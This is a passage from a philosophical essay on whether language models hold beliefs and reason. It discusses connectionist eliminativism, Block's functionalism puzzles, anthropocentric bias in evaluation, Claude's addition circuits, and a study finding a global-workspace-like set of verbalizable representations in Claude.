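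To support premise 2, they built two small networks. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each sentence as sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. They trained the network on sixteen sentences until its output was above 0.9 for true ones, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which it had not been trained on.

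The network's knowledge consisted of

16 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 68

weights, plus five constants, one for each hidden and output unit. Any one of these numbers helped to store information about many sentences. An older kind of model might have given each fact its own labeled node in a diagram, which a researcher could delete. In Network A, no part stood for the fact that dogs have fur, so Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether that fact had helped to produce a particular answer.

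They trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no single difference could be identified as encoding the new fact. Both stored the information that dogs have fur, yet the networks had nothing in common that a theory of weights and units could describe. In everyday psychology, by contrast, we can generalize about people who believe that dogs have fur.

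Premise 3 depends on a comparison with the history of science. Chemists decided that phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, did not exist. Astronomers decided that Ptolemy had been wrong about how the planets moved, but they still thought the planets existed. Ramsey and colleagues think that if memory turned out to work like their kind of network, beliefs would not exist, like phlogiston, but they admit that this is a judgment call.

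Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can infer from the argument's premises that human minds are not such networks. Nobody can make the same inference about a language model, because we already know it is such a network. But the argument can show that people have beliefs and models lack them only if human memory is organized differently in the relevant way. If brains also store many facts in the same connections, premise 1 either rules out human beliefs too or sets too strict a requirement for belief.

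### Do beliefs have to be separate parts?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts most of premise 1. She agrees that beliefs are internal states that cause what people do, though she doubts that anyone loses exactly one. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. Her main objection is that a state can be separate in one theory without being a separate part in a more detailed theory. Geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle cell anemia, and she argues that this could be true even if biochemistry had no special category for the chemical structure that makes up the gene. (Her example is not ideal, since biochemists know exactly which change in the gene causes the disease.)

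Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, whom Egan mentions as defending a similar position, give a clearer example. Water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. Particular molecules broke the glass, but the flask also cracked because the water was boiling. The temperature made it nearly certain that some molecules or other would hit the glass hard enough to break it. A belief might explain an action in the same way, even if different combinations of weights produced the action on different occasions.

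This shows how a belief could be a cause without being a separate part of the network. It helps less with Clouseau, whose two beliefs might be spread over the same weights. To say that he relied on his belief about the hotel and not the one about the train, we need some difference between the two. They might differ in what would have happened if he had lacked one or the other, but that test is useful only if the network can lose one belief without losing the other.

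Egan also questions whether everyday psychology includes any claim about how the mind is organized inside. Children of six or seven are good at attributing beliefs, but there is no evidence that they have opinions about how beliefs are stored. Adults agree about what other people believe while disagreeing, or knowing nothing, about what beliefs are made of. *Beyond Eliminativism* similarly argues that a good explanation can group together physically different mechanisms, and that words like "belief" may do this even if they pick out no discrete states inside us. If so, it doesn't matter that Networks A and B share no arrangement of weights.

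Others reject the comparison with phlogiston. The philosopher William Lycan expected "belief" to refer to some inner state that carries information, even if that state had few of the properties people associate with beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues reply that by that standard we could say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Neither side has a rule for how wrong we can be about something before we should say that it doesn't exist.

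### What separable features do to premise 2

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether their networks might store each fact separately in a way nobody had noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence without affecting the others. They conceded that finding this kind of hidden storage in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but said their critics had to show that it was likely.

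A fact can be spread across several neurons and still be separable from other facts. Suppose that a network represents how likely it is that the hotel is closed, a, and how likely it is that the train is out of service, b, using two neurons:

h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b.

Both neurons carry information about both facts. But a is (h₁ + h₂) / 2 and b is (h₁ − h₂) / 2, so the rest of the network can recover each one separately. Adding 0.1 to both neurons raises a by 0.1 and leaves b unchanged. Egan cites a simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which someone could add or delete a single representation even though it was spread out this way.

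Researchers have since found many separable states in trained networks. They have changed an opponent's disc into the current player's in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, and replaced Claude's representation of Texas with one of California while it was working out a state capital. The question about Clouseau can also be answered in the Texas example. Claude could have got from Dallas to "Austin" through Texas or by a direct link, and the attribution graph indicated that it used both.

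This evidence is strongest for states that a model is using at the moment. Ramsey and colleagues anticipated the suggestion that patterns of activation are beliefs, and replied that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a pattern of activation disappears when the network moves on to another input. They added that a network has only one pattern at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs at once. Features weaken this point, because one pattern can contain many of them. But a feature that is active now is still more like a passing thought than a lasting belief.

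A lasting belief would have to depend on the weights. The closest match to Henry forgetting where the keys are is an experiment in which researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The edit also changed the model's answers to related questions, but it may have used a pathway that was dormant before. Most known features also represent concepts, such as a bridge or a state, rather than whole propositions. So Premise 2 looks false of much that happens while a model answers a question, but it is still an open question whether it is false of everything the model knows when nobody is asking.

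### A body run by remote control

Egan thinks that some discoveries would show that a system has no beliefs, no matter how it behaved. She adapts a story by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke in which a robot behaves just like a typical human, but Martian scientists control its movements and speech remotely. Someone who knew nothing about the Martians could predict the robot's behavior very well by attributing beliefs and desires to it. They would still be mistaken, because the beliefs and desires that cause the behavior belong to the Martians.

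Egan concludes that a believer must meet an autonomy condition, which requires only that no outside agent controls its body and speech. She sees a similar idea in the law. If a hypnotist really did make someone kill, a court would not convict the hypnotized person of murder, provided that the hypnotized person hadn't paid the hypnotist to do it.

The intuition about the robot is strong, but distance does not produce it. A chatbot on a phone is also run by remote control, since a model in a data center chooses its words. If anything there thinks, it is the model and not the phone. In both cases, learning about the remote control changes which system we should attribute the thoughts to. If a company's language model turned out to be a room full of people typing, those people, rather than any software, would have done the thinking in its conversations.

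The developers of a real model choose how to train it but don't choose the words of each reply, so an ordinary model meets Egan's condition. Experiments that force a feature to stay active are closer to hypnosis. When Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers were controlling its bridge feature, so the remark is poor evidence of what Claude usually takes itself to be.

### "It only predicts the next token"

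People who deny that language models think usually argue that a model only predicts tokens, only multiplies matrices, or only applies shortcuts. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) assess two strategies behind such remarks and find neither decisive.

The robustness strategy, as they call it, starts from a model's failures. Suppose a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor will begin to suspect that she has been cheating or that he has been reusing questions. Similarly, if a model solves a problem but fails on slight variations of it, the ability it seemed to have may no longer be the best explanation of its successes.

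Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of inference but warn that failures can have other causes. For example, some models have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so its mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

People make strange mistakes too. Many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle, in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon then says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. One commentator took this as a sign of "pure regurgitation", but nobody concludes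 from the Moses question that people can't reason.

The comparison works well for isolated mistakes but less well if a model fails on most variations of a problem, since people who miss the trick about Moses can usually see it once someone points it out. It is also hard to say how different a variation has to be to count as a real test. A story about a false belief with new names may be too close to the training text, and Grzankowski and colleagues think that defenders of the strategy should be able to say how much novelty is enough.

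The other strategy, which Grzankowski and colleagues call etiological, appeals to how developers trained a model or how the model produces its output. In one version, these facts are taken to explain the behavior already, so there is no need to attribute thought to the model. Grzankowski and colleagues hold that such an argument succeeds only if its explanation competes with the one that mentions thought and is better than it.

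A mechanistic explanation of a system's behavior is often compatible with the claim that the system thinks. An account of the nerve signals that made someone reach for a glass does not show that she wasn't thirsty. Prediction can also require reasoning. Continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small logic problem, and training a model to predict text does not prevent it from learning to solve such problems.

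Where the explanations do compete, the one without mental states is simpler, but it may predict too little. "It predicts tokens" fits any output a model could produce, whereas "it keeps track of what people believe" implies that the model will do well on other stories about false beliefs, and so could turn out to be wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that token prediction alone doesn't imply failure on unusual stories. That follows from the more specific hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns, which a system trained to predict tokens might or might not do.

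In another version of the argument, a model's history rules out thought. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's states of mind by predicting what they write, or from later training on people's preferences. The argument also depends on a premise that many philosophers would reject, that understanding requires a particular kind of history.

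Grzankowski and colleagues start from the view that we should attribute thought to a system that seems to think unless there is a good reason not to. For language models, the gaming problem is already a reason for caution. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that training on human reports of experience plausibly explains why models produce such reports, and that this explanation competes with the one that models have experiences. Training on human text seems to explain a sentence like "I have thought about this carefully" in the same way, but it seems to explain a correct answer to a hard new problem much less well.

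### Explaining a capacity and explaining it away

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when he saw small, unintended movements by the questioner, and that he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. These findings showed that Hans wasn't doing arithmetic. Working out how the gears in a mechanical calculator carry a digit also explains some correct answers, but it doesn't show that the calculator can't add.

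Pfungst's explanation competed with the claim that Hans could calculate, and it correctly predicted when he would fail. Many interpretability findings are specific enough to do the same, unlike remarks about matrix multiplication. If researchers discovered that a model had stored the answers to a set of puzzles, they could explain its correct answers without supposing that it worked them out, and they could expect it to do badly on new puzzles. The objections to "it only predicts tokens" would not apply to this discovery.

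A discovery about a system's mechanism can discredit one claim about the system without discrediting another, so anyone who calls the discovery a debunking has to say exactly which claim it debunks. Claude adds two numbers by combining an estimate with a rule for the last digit. This explains how Claude gets the right total, so it is no reason to deny that Claude can add. But it does discredit Claude's statement that it carried the 1, an account it probably learned from people's descriptions of addition.

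### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to state such claims more exactly. They define understanding as grasping how things are connected, and divide it into three tiers, each with its own kind of internal organization.

Conceptual understanding depends on features that connect different descriptions of the same thing. To show that Claude had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, not just for bridges or famous landmarks, researchers checked that the feature was most active only when the text discussed that bridge. Other features respond to a wide range of inputs. One for eyes responds to words for "eye" in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws an eye.

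In state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects features to represent particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding goes further because the model finds a compact circuit that covers many facts it would otherwise have to memorize. The main example is "grokking", a sudden switch from memorized examples to a general method, which occurred in the modular addition network. Measures of a network's internal complexity typically fall during this switch, as one would expect if a rule had replaced a long list of examples.

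A model that reaches a higher tier still uses simpler methods. It may recite memorized passages, use statistics about short sequences of words or apply crude rules of thumb, sometimes alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think that researchers should ask which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task, and that it is a mistake to ask where language models in general belong on the scale.

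This makes debunking harder, because finding a shortcut does not show that a model uses nothing else. Suppose that a model answers "Austin" whenever the total support for that answer is above 4. If a memorized link contributes 5 and a two-step inference also contributes 5, then disabling the inference changes nothing:

5 + 5 = 10, and 5 + 0 = 5, which is still above 4.

A researcher who stopped there might decide that the inference was idle. But if she disabled the memorized link instead, the inference would be enough to produce the answer by itself. If the inference contributed only 1, the first experiment would again change nothing, while the second would leave a total of 1 and the answer would disappear. She needs both experiments to tell these cases apart. (Everyday psychology has room for the first case, since Clouseau might have had two good reasons to think the butler was lying and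 used both.)

The mixture of general principles and crude associations in a model matters to users even if it doesn't settle whether models understand. One answer may come from a principle and another, equally fluent, from an association, and the text may not show which is which. Evidence that a model understands one question is therefore weaker evidence that it understands the next than it would be for a person, although people also rely on rules of thumb.

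### Which discoveries would defeat an attribution?

On almost any theory of thinking, we would have to stop attributing thought to a program if we learned that a person was typing its replies. On most theories, a program that looked up every reply in a table, like Block's machine, would not think either, though a strict behaviorist could hold that it does. Nobody expects to make either discovery about today's leading models.

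More realistic discoveries show that narrower claims are false. If a model had memorized the answer to a puzzle, it did not work out the answer on that occasion, though it might be able to work out the answers to other puzzles. If a supposed belief has no effect on anything the model does, then on most theories that state is not a belief. The model might still believe the same thing through another state.

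Other findings show only that a model works in an unfamiliar way. For example, it may receive tokens instead of letters, store many facts in the same weights, or add along two paths at once. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that a Martian or a robot could know a human language as well as we do even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different from ours. Block himself thought that the mechanism matters, but he did not require it to be like ours.

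The hardest cases lie in between, such as language models that do arithmetic with a large collection of narrow rules. This counts against them if reasoning must follow a general rule, but not if reasoning is judged only by what they can do. The disagreement is partly about the word "reasoning" and partly empirical. Someone who says that the rules are mere shortcuts should be able to use them to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

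## What ideas of thinking do the internal criteria take for granted?

People may agree about every narrow rule a model uses but disagree about whether the rules amount to reasoning, because they have different criteria for reasoning. Experiments on the model don't supply a criterion. A criterion is theory-laden if it presupposes a contested theory of what thinking is. Someone who rejects that theory can accept the experimental finding, reject the conclusion about whether the model thinks, and object that the researcher assumed what she set out to show.

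### Where theory enters

A researcher needs some idea of what a model might represent before she can train a probe for it. With Othello-GPT, whether simple probes found the board depended on whether the squares were labeled "black or white" or "mine or yours". Beckmann and Queloz describe a related problem in choosing examples. Suppose she trains a probe for politicians on some texts that mention politicians and others that don't. The texts in the first group also all mention a person and relate to politics, so the probe may learn to detect either of those instead. She can add texts about footballers and tax laws to the second group, but only if she has thought of these alternatives. With belief, people don't agree on what the alternatives are. Someone who thinks that supposing something for the sake of argument is a weak kind of belief will sort the examples differently from someone who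 thinks it isn't belief at all.

Researchers also need a theory to interpret their findings. In an example from Millière and Buckner, flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. To say that the frog has mistaken a bee for a fly, we need a theory on which the state is supposed to respond to flies, perhaps because detecting flies helped frogs survive. Similarly, suppose that a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, a probe reads "plural" from its activations, and shifting the activations toward "singular" corrects the verb. This is evidence that the model misrepresented the subject only if we have a theory of what those activations are supposed to represent. Without such a theory, the experiment shows only that the activations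 influenced the verb.

Definitions of reasoning vary at least as much. Paul Boghossian holds that someone infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to justify it. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require sentence-like representations and a logical rule, but the reasoner doesn't have to appreciate the rule. Buckner has proposed a looser definition that allows map-like representations and rules of thumb, so that it can include animals. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to trace variables through simple programs. Given "a = 7, b = a, c = b", it can work out that c is 7, and its method doesn't depend on the particular letters and numbers. The network seems to meet Buckner's definition but probably fails Boghossian's, since there is little reason to think it takes one thing to justify another. Millière and Buckner think it is an open question whether the network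 meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition, partly because it is unclear whether its representations are sentence-like.

Using humans as the standard brings in further assumptions. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question the assumptions that models must reason in natural language and that researchers should test them on benchmarks designed for people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the tendency to judge nonhumans against an inflated picture of what people can do, which Buckner called "anthropofabulation". For example, a critic might expect a model to get nearly every verb right before crediting it with grammar, but dismiss people's mistakes as slips.

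### Too narrow or too broad

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block calls a theory "chauvinist" if it denies minds to things that have them and "liberal" if it attributes minds to things that don't. He argues that functionalism can't avoid both errors.

He explains functionalism with a machine that sells Coke for a dime. It has two states, S₁ and S₂. In S₁, a dime buys a Coke, while a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to S₂. In S₂, a nickel buys a Coke, a dime buys a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S₁. The two states are defined entirely by this behavior, so the machine can be built from any parts that produce it. Nobody thinks the machine wants a dime, but functionalists define wanting in a similar way, with a far more complicated description.

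Block then imagines a body like yours that communicates by radio with a billion people. Each person follows one line of a table that describes you, such as "if the card says G and light 17 goes on, press button 191 and change the card to M". For an hour, the whole system's states are connected the way yours are. Block doubts that the system has a mind, but his doubt is mainly about feeling, so the example is less persuasive about reasoning or belief.

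A functionalist could exclude this system by requiring a mind to work the way scientific psychology says human minds do. But that would be chauvinist, because it would also exclude Block's Martians, whose brains might store answers that ours work out each time, or reason from few axioms and many rules, where ours use many axioms and few rules.

The same problem affects descriptions of a mind's inputs and outputs. If outputs have to be movements of arms and legs, a snakelike creature can't count as having a mind. If they can be anything at all, Bolivia's economy could count as having one, because a rich sheik could manipulate the country's finances until they had the same pattern of causes and effects as his own mental states. He could use any economic quantities to make the match, including the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. The flexible mappings that match any network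 to any algorithm allow much the same freedom. Allowing only simple mappings might exclude Bolivia, but it might also exclude a mind whose states are hard to describe simply.

Block presents this as a challenge rather than a proof, asking anyone who proposes a criterion to explain how it avoids both errors. He also suggests a principle that seems useful for language models. If the only reason to think a system has a mind is that someone built it to act like us, differences between its internal processing and ours are a reason for doubt. Like the gaming problem, this applies much better to a chatbot's remarks about itself than to a new proof it produces. The principle makes human-like processing relevant but not required.

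### One way of adding, three verdicts

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. Even if everyone accepts this account, they can still ask whether the model is reasoning about the numbers.

If reasoning means applying rules to symbols, Claude probably doesn't reason when it does this addition. Someone adding in columns treats each digit as a symbol and applies the same few rules to every column. Claude estimates the sum using features for approximate sizes, such as "near 36", and gets the last digit from a memorized association that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The attribution graph contains no general rule for working through a string of digits.

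If reasoning means doing what people do, whether Claude reasons when it adds depends on which people we compare it with and which part of the method we look at. Claude doesn't carry the 1, which children learn to do at school. But like many people, it has memorized the sums of single digits, and it also makes rough estimates, as people do.

If reasoning means having a method that works reliably on new cases, Claude does better. Suppose that one path gives the remainder when the sum is divided by m, and the other gives an estimate. Together they determine the sum as long as

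|estimate − sum| < m / 2.

For the last digit, m is 10, so the estimate has to be off by less than 5. If a model computed only whether the sum was odd or even, m would be 2 and the estimate would have to be off by less than 1. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar split in other models, where MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly compute properties such as whether it is odd or even.

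The formula also shows where the method might fail. An error of 5 is about 5 percent of 95, but only about 0.05 percent of 9,500. To add longer numbers, a model would need a much better estimate or another path that gave more digits. Experiments would have to show whether Claude has either, and on this criterion the result affects how much credit it deserves.

The table applies the same criteria to three other ways of adding.

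| Method | Applies rules to symbols | Matches how people add | Works on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person adding in columns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude's two paths | No | Partly | Yes, if the estimate is close enough |
| The small network that adds by rotation | No | No | Yes, within its range |
| A stored list of answers | No | Partly | No |

Claude's method and the stored list differ only in the last column, so anyone who ignores how well a method generalizes will have trouble explaining why Claude's is better than the list.

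### Holding models to a human standard

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers worry a great deal about seeing human qualities in models that lack them but too little about the opposite mistake, and it describes two forms of that mistake.

"Auxiliary oversight" means assuming that a model's failure always shows that it lacks the ability being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' grammar with sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They asked models which sentence was better English, and also compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. Models often did better on the probability comparison, so some apparently had trouble answering questions about grammar rather than with grammar itself. In another example, people had outperformed models on complicated nested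 sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

Internal evidence can reveal this sort of mistake. During training, the small network that learned modular addition formed a general method while it still had many memorized answers. Those answers interfered with the method, and the network did badly on new sums until training had removed the memorized answers. Anyone who looked only at its scores then would have concluded that it had not yet learned a general method.

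Almost any failure can be excused this way, so the excuse needs a limit. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts that normally produce success or from something else. But what counts as something else can depend on a theory. Models did well on puzzles about patterns of letters and worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do poorly. This reply succeeds only if counting positions is separate from seeing the analogy.

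Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias "mechanistic chauvinism", the view that "all cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds". A mechanistic chauvinist sees any real difference from the human method as a sign that a model lacks the ability, however well it performs. Millière and Rathkopf also use addition as their example. They say that a model with a general algorithm could be competent at addition even if people use a different one, whereas a model with a giant table of answers would not be.

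This is sensible, but it relies on the criterion in the table's last column, which is itself a view about what competence is. Millière and Rathkopf define a bias as reasoning that lacks adequate justification, so someone with a good argument that thinking requires applying rules to symbols is not biased, even if people are the only clear examples. They also want to compare systems by their algorithms, ignoring what the systems are made of. Otherwise, they say, a definition could exclude silicon computers before anyone examined one. Their proposal keeps the question empirical partly by setting aside Searle's theory. He would object that if thinking depends on the causal powers of a brain, what a system is made of may matter very much.

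### How do people add?

Using people as the standard is hard because psychologists disagree about how people do even simple sums. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* lists several ways to add 5 and 7. Someone might remember the answer, count up seven from 5, or break the problem into 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12.

The usual view is that adults remember the answers to small sums, but the question is unsettled. *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains* cites an experiment in which response times rose steadily with each increase of one in the numbers being added. We would expect this if people count very quickly, since each extra step adds a little time. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, defend the counting explanation against critics who see no reason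 to give up the older view.

If people do count, many of them are wrong about their own method. According to *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, most children over ten report remembering the answers to small sums without silently counting, but they may be counting too fast to notice. Claude's mistake about its own method was bigger, because it described a step it never took, while these children would only be leaving steps out.

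People's logic also depends on shortcuts. In a well-known test, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over the A and the 7, but many people choose the 4 instead of the 7. They do better when the rule is about underage drinking and they have to decide whose drink or age to check, although the logic is the same. Millière and Buckner report that people are also more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, and that language models show similar effects. They also cite evidence that a language model can have a general circuit for this kind of argument, but that the model's knowledge of the world can override it.

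People use shortcuts too, so a critic who argues that models don't reason because they use shortcuts would have to say the same about people. But the similarity is weak evidence that models reason as people do, because models could have picked up people's errors from the training text. People can also put a shortcut aside and work through a sum in columns when the answer matters. A fair comparison would test whether models recognize when their shortcuts are unreliable and switch to a better method.

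### Can researchers correct for their theories?

One reply to the charge of theory-ladenness is that behavioral tests rely on theories too. For example, whether researchers test a model's grammar by asking it questions or by measuring its probabilities depends on what they think grammatical ability is. Williams and colleagues also argue that the contrast between behavioral and mechanistic research is misleading, since the search for a mechanism usually starts from a description of behavior. Giving up internal evidence would therefore not remove the need for theoretical assumptions. This is a good answer to someone who thinks behavior is neutral, but it doesn't tell us which theory to use. It also doesn't show that the two kinds of evidence are equally theory-laden, since almost everyone agrees that 36 plus 59 is 95 but far fewer agree about how a thinker should work it out.

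Researchers can also fix a criterion, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief, before they look inside a model. A researcher who has accepted that a representation of truth should handle negation can't dismiss negated sentences as unimportant when her probe fails on them. Fixing the criterion stops researchers from adjusting it to get the verdict they want, but the criterion may itself be wrong. If researchers had promised to judge Othello-GPT only by linear probes for black and white discs, they would have had to give the wrong verdict. Some freedom to revise a criterion is therefore useful, although researchers can also use it to protect a conclusion they favor.

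Another option is to apply several theories at once. If they agree, the verdict doesn't depend on choosing between them. If they disagree, one could weight each theory by how likely it is to be true:

P(reasons) = sum over theories of P(theory) × P(reasons | theory, findings).

Suppose that, given the findings about Claude's addition, the chance that it reasons is 0.9 if reliable generalization is the right criterion, 0.3 if matching people is, and 0.1 if following rules over symbols is. Someone who gives these theories probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets

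0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.56.

Someone who swaps the first and last weights gets

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.32.

They agree about the circuit and differ only in their philosophy. The calculation makes their disagreement precise, but it doesn't show whose weights are better. It also treats the theories as rival hypotheses about one thing. If people mean different things by "reasoning", the average doesn't measure anything, and it would be better to report each theory's verdict separately. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* suggests something similar for belief, which it would treat as having several dimensions that come in degrees. Agreement between theories may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them, including global workspace theory, began as accounts of the human mind and may reflect its peculiarities.

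The most promising remedy is for researchers to revise their initial criterion in light of what they find. People once classed whales as fish because of their shape and habitat. Biologists eventually decided that these were a poor guide, because whales also breathe air, have warm blood and feed their young on milk, properties that occur together in a large group of other animals. Millière and Rathkopf recommend a similar approach to models. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea that human abilities can guide the initial search without being necessary conditions. As researchers learn more about the mechanisms, they revise their descriptions of the abilities and use the new descriptions to guide the next search.

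When the small addition network succeeded on new sums, it did so with a more compact mechanism that no longer relied on memorized answers, which suggests what such a cluster of properties might look like. If these properties went together in many systems, we could reasonably say that a system with them can add, even if it never carried digits.

But researchers have to decide which systems to study first. If they start only with people and animals, they may mistake a feature of brains for a feature of thought, but if they include chatbots, critics will say they have assumed that chatbots think. Block saw that the choice of where to start was also a problem for his own version of the idea, a "universal psychology" covering every creature with a mind. He expected the resulting theory to depend somewhat on which creatures we happened to discover first.

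The properties might also not cluster in language models. In people, the abilities to explain a method, apply it to new cases and notice one's mistakes often go together, but a language model might have any one of them without the others. The gaming problem also arises here. Outward signs of thought may go together in a model simply because they do in its training text, though internal properties are less exposed to this problem.

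Finally, the search may end with categories that no longer match the original question. Millière and Rathkopf think it could produce new concepts suited to the strengths and weaknesses of machines. Someone who asked whether a model reasons might then learn that it does something that resembles reasoning in some respects but has no ordinary name. Block thought that even with a successful universal psychology, there would be no definite answer about many possible creatures.

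## What does the workspace found inside Claude show?

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested Claude against a set of criteria from a theory of the human mind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can describe, call up on request and reason with, while most of its processing goes on without them. The researchers compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think the human brain contains.

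### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a neuronal version. On this theory, the brain has many specialized processes that run in parallel and mostly in isolation. One turns sounds into words, for example, and another keeps you upright. Information that stays within one process is unconscious. If it enters a shared workspace, the other processes can use it, so you can talk about it, hold it in mind or plan around it. The workspace has room for very little at a time, which may be why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

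This is a theory of conscious access, which may not be the same as feeling. Ned Block, who invented the lookup machine, drew the distinction in 1995. A mental state is access conscious if it is available for reasoning and for controlling action and speech. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Access concerns what a system can do with information, so it bears on whether Claude thinks, whether or not Claude feels anything.

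Gurnee and colleagues take five properties of conscious access from the theory:

- Report: the system can put the content into words if someone asks.
- Control: it can bring a content to mind on request and hold it there while doing something else.
- Internal reasoning: it can use the content as a step toward an answer without expressing it.
- Flexible use: the same content can serve many different tasks.
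- Selectivity: routine processing doesn't need it.

They used only the first property to find their representations, and then tested whether those representations also had the other four.

### The Jacobian lens

To find what Claude could put into words, the researchers developed a method called the Jacobian lens. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and let h(final, t′) be the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The lens for layer ℓ is

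J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

taken over tokens t and t′ in 1,000 prompts. The fraction is a Jacobian, which is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one number at the last layer changes when someone slightly increases one number at layer ℓ.

To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score:

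scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h).

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and W_U is the model's table for converting them into scores. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

The researchers averaged across prompts because they wanted to find a general readiness to output a word, not an effect peculiar to one prompt. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in each of 1,000 prompts, while a small push in another direction raises it by 30 in one prompt and has no effect in the rest. The averages are 0.3 and 0.03, so the lens gives more weight to the first direction.

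The lens gives each token its own direction at each layer, called a lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space part of an activation as the closest match they can make by adding a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. This part accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in Claude's activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they studied, the lists of words started making sense a little over a third of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, they mostly matched the word the model was about to produce.

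### From report to reasoning

When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. The researchers then measured how much of the "soccer" and "rugby" vectors the activations contained and swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else, and the model answered "Rugby" instead.

The researchers had selected these vectors for their effect on what the model says, so the swap was likely to have some effect. For a fairer test, they used a different method, the one Lindsey had used for "bread", to obtain a pattern for each item. They split each pattern into its J-space part, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. They then scaled every change to the same size and repeated the swaps. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials with lens vectors, 59 percent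 with the J-space part and 5 percent with the remainder. The 5 percent fell to zero when they held the relevant J-space values fixed, so the remainder seems to have affected the answer only through the J-space.

Claude also had some control over what the lens showed. When the researchers asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven", though Claude wrote only the sentence. When they told it to ignore a topic, the topic appeared less often than when they told it to think about the topic, but more often than when they didn't mention it. People who try not to think of a white bear have the same trouble. In a related test, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 percent of trials in which Claude was told to suppress a thought, and never when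 it was told to think it. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of self-monitoring, but they haven't shown that the words result from failing to suppress the thought rather than from the instruction to suppress it.

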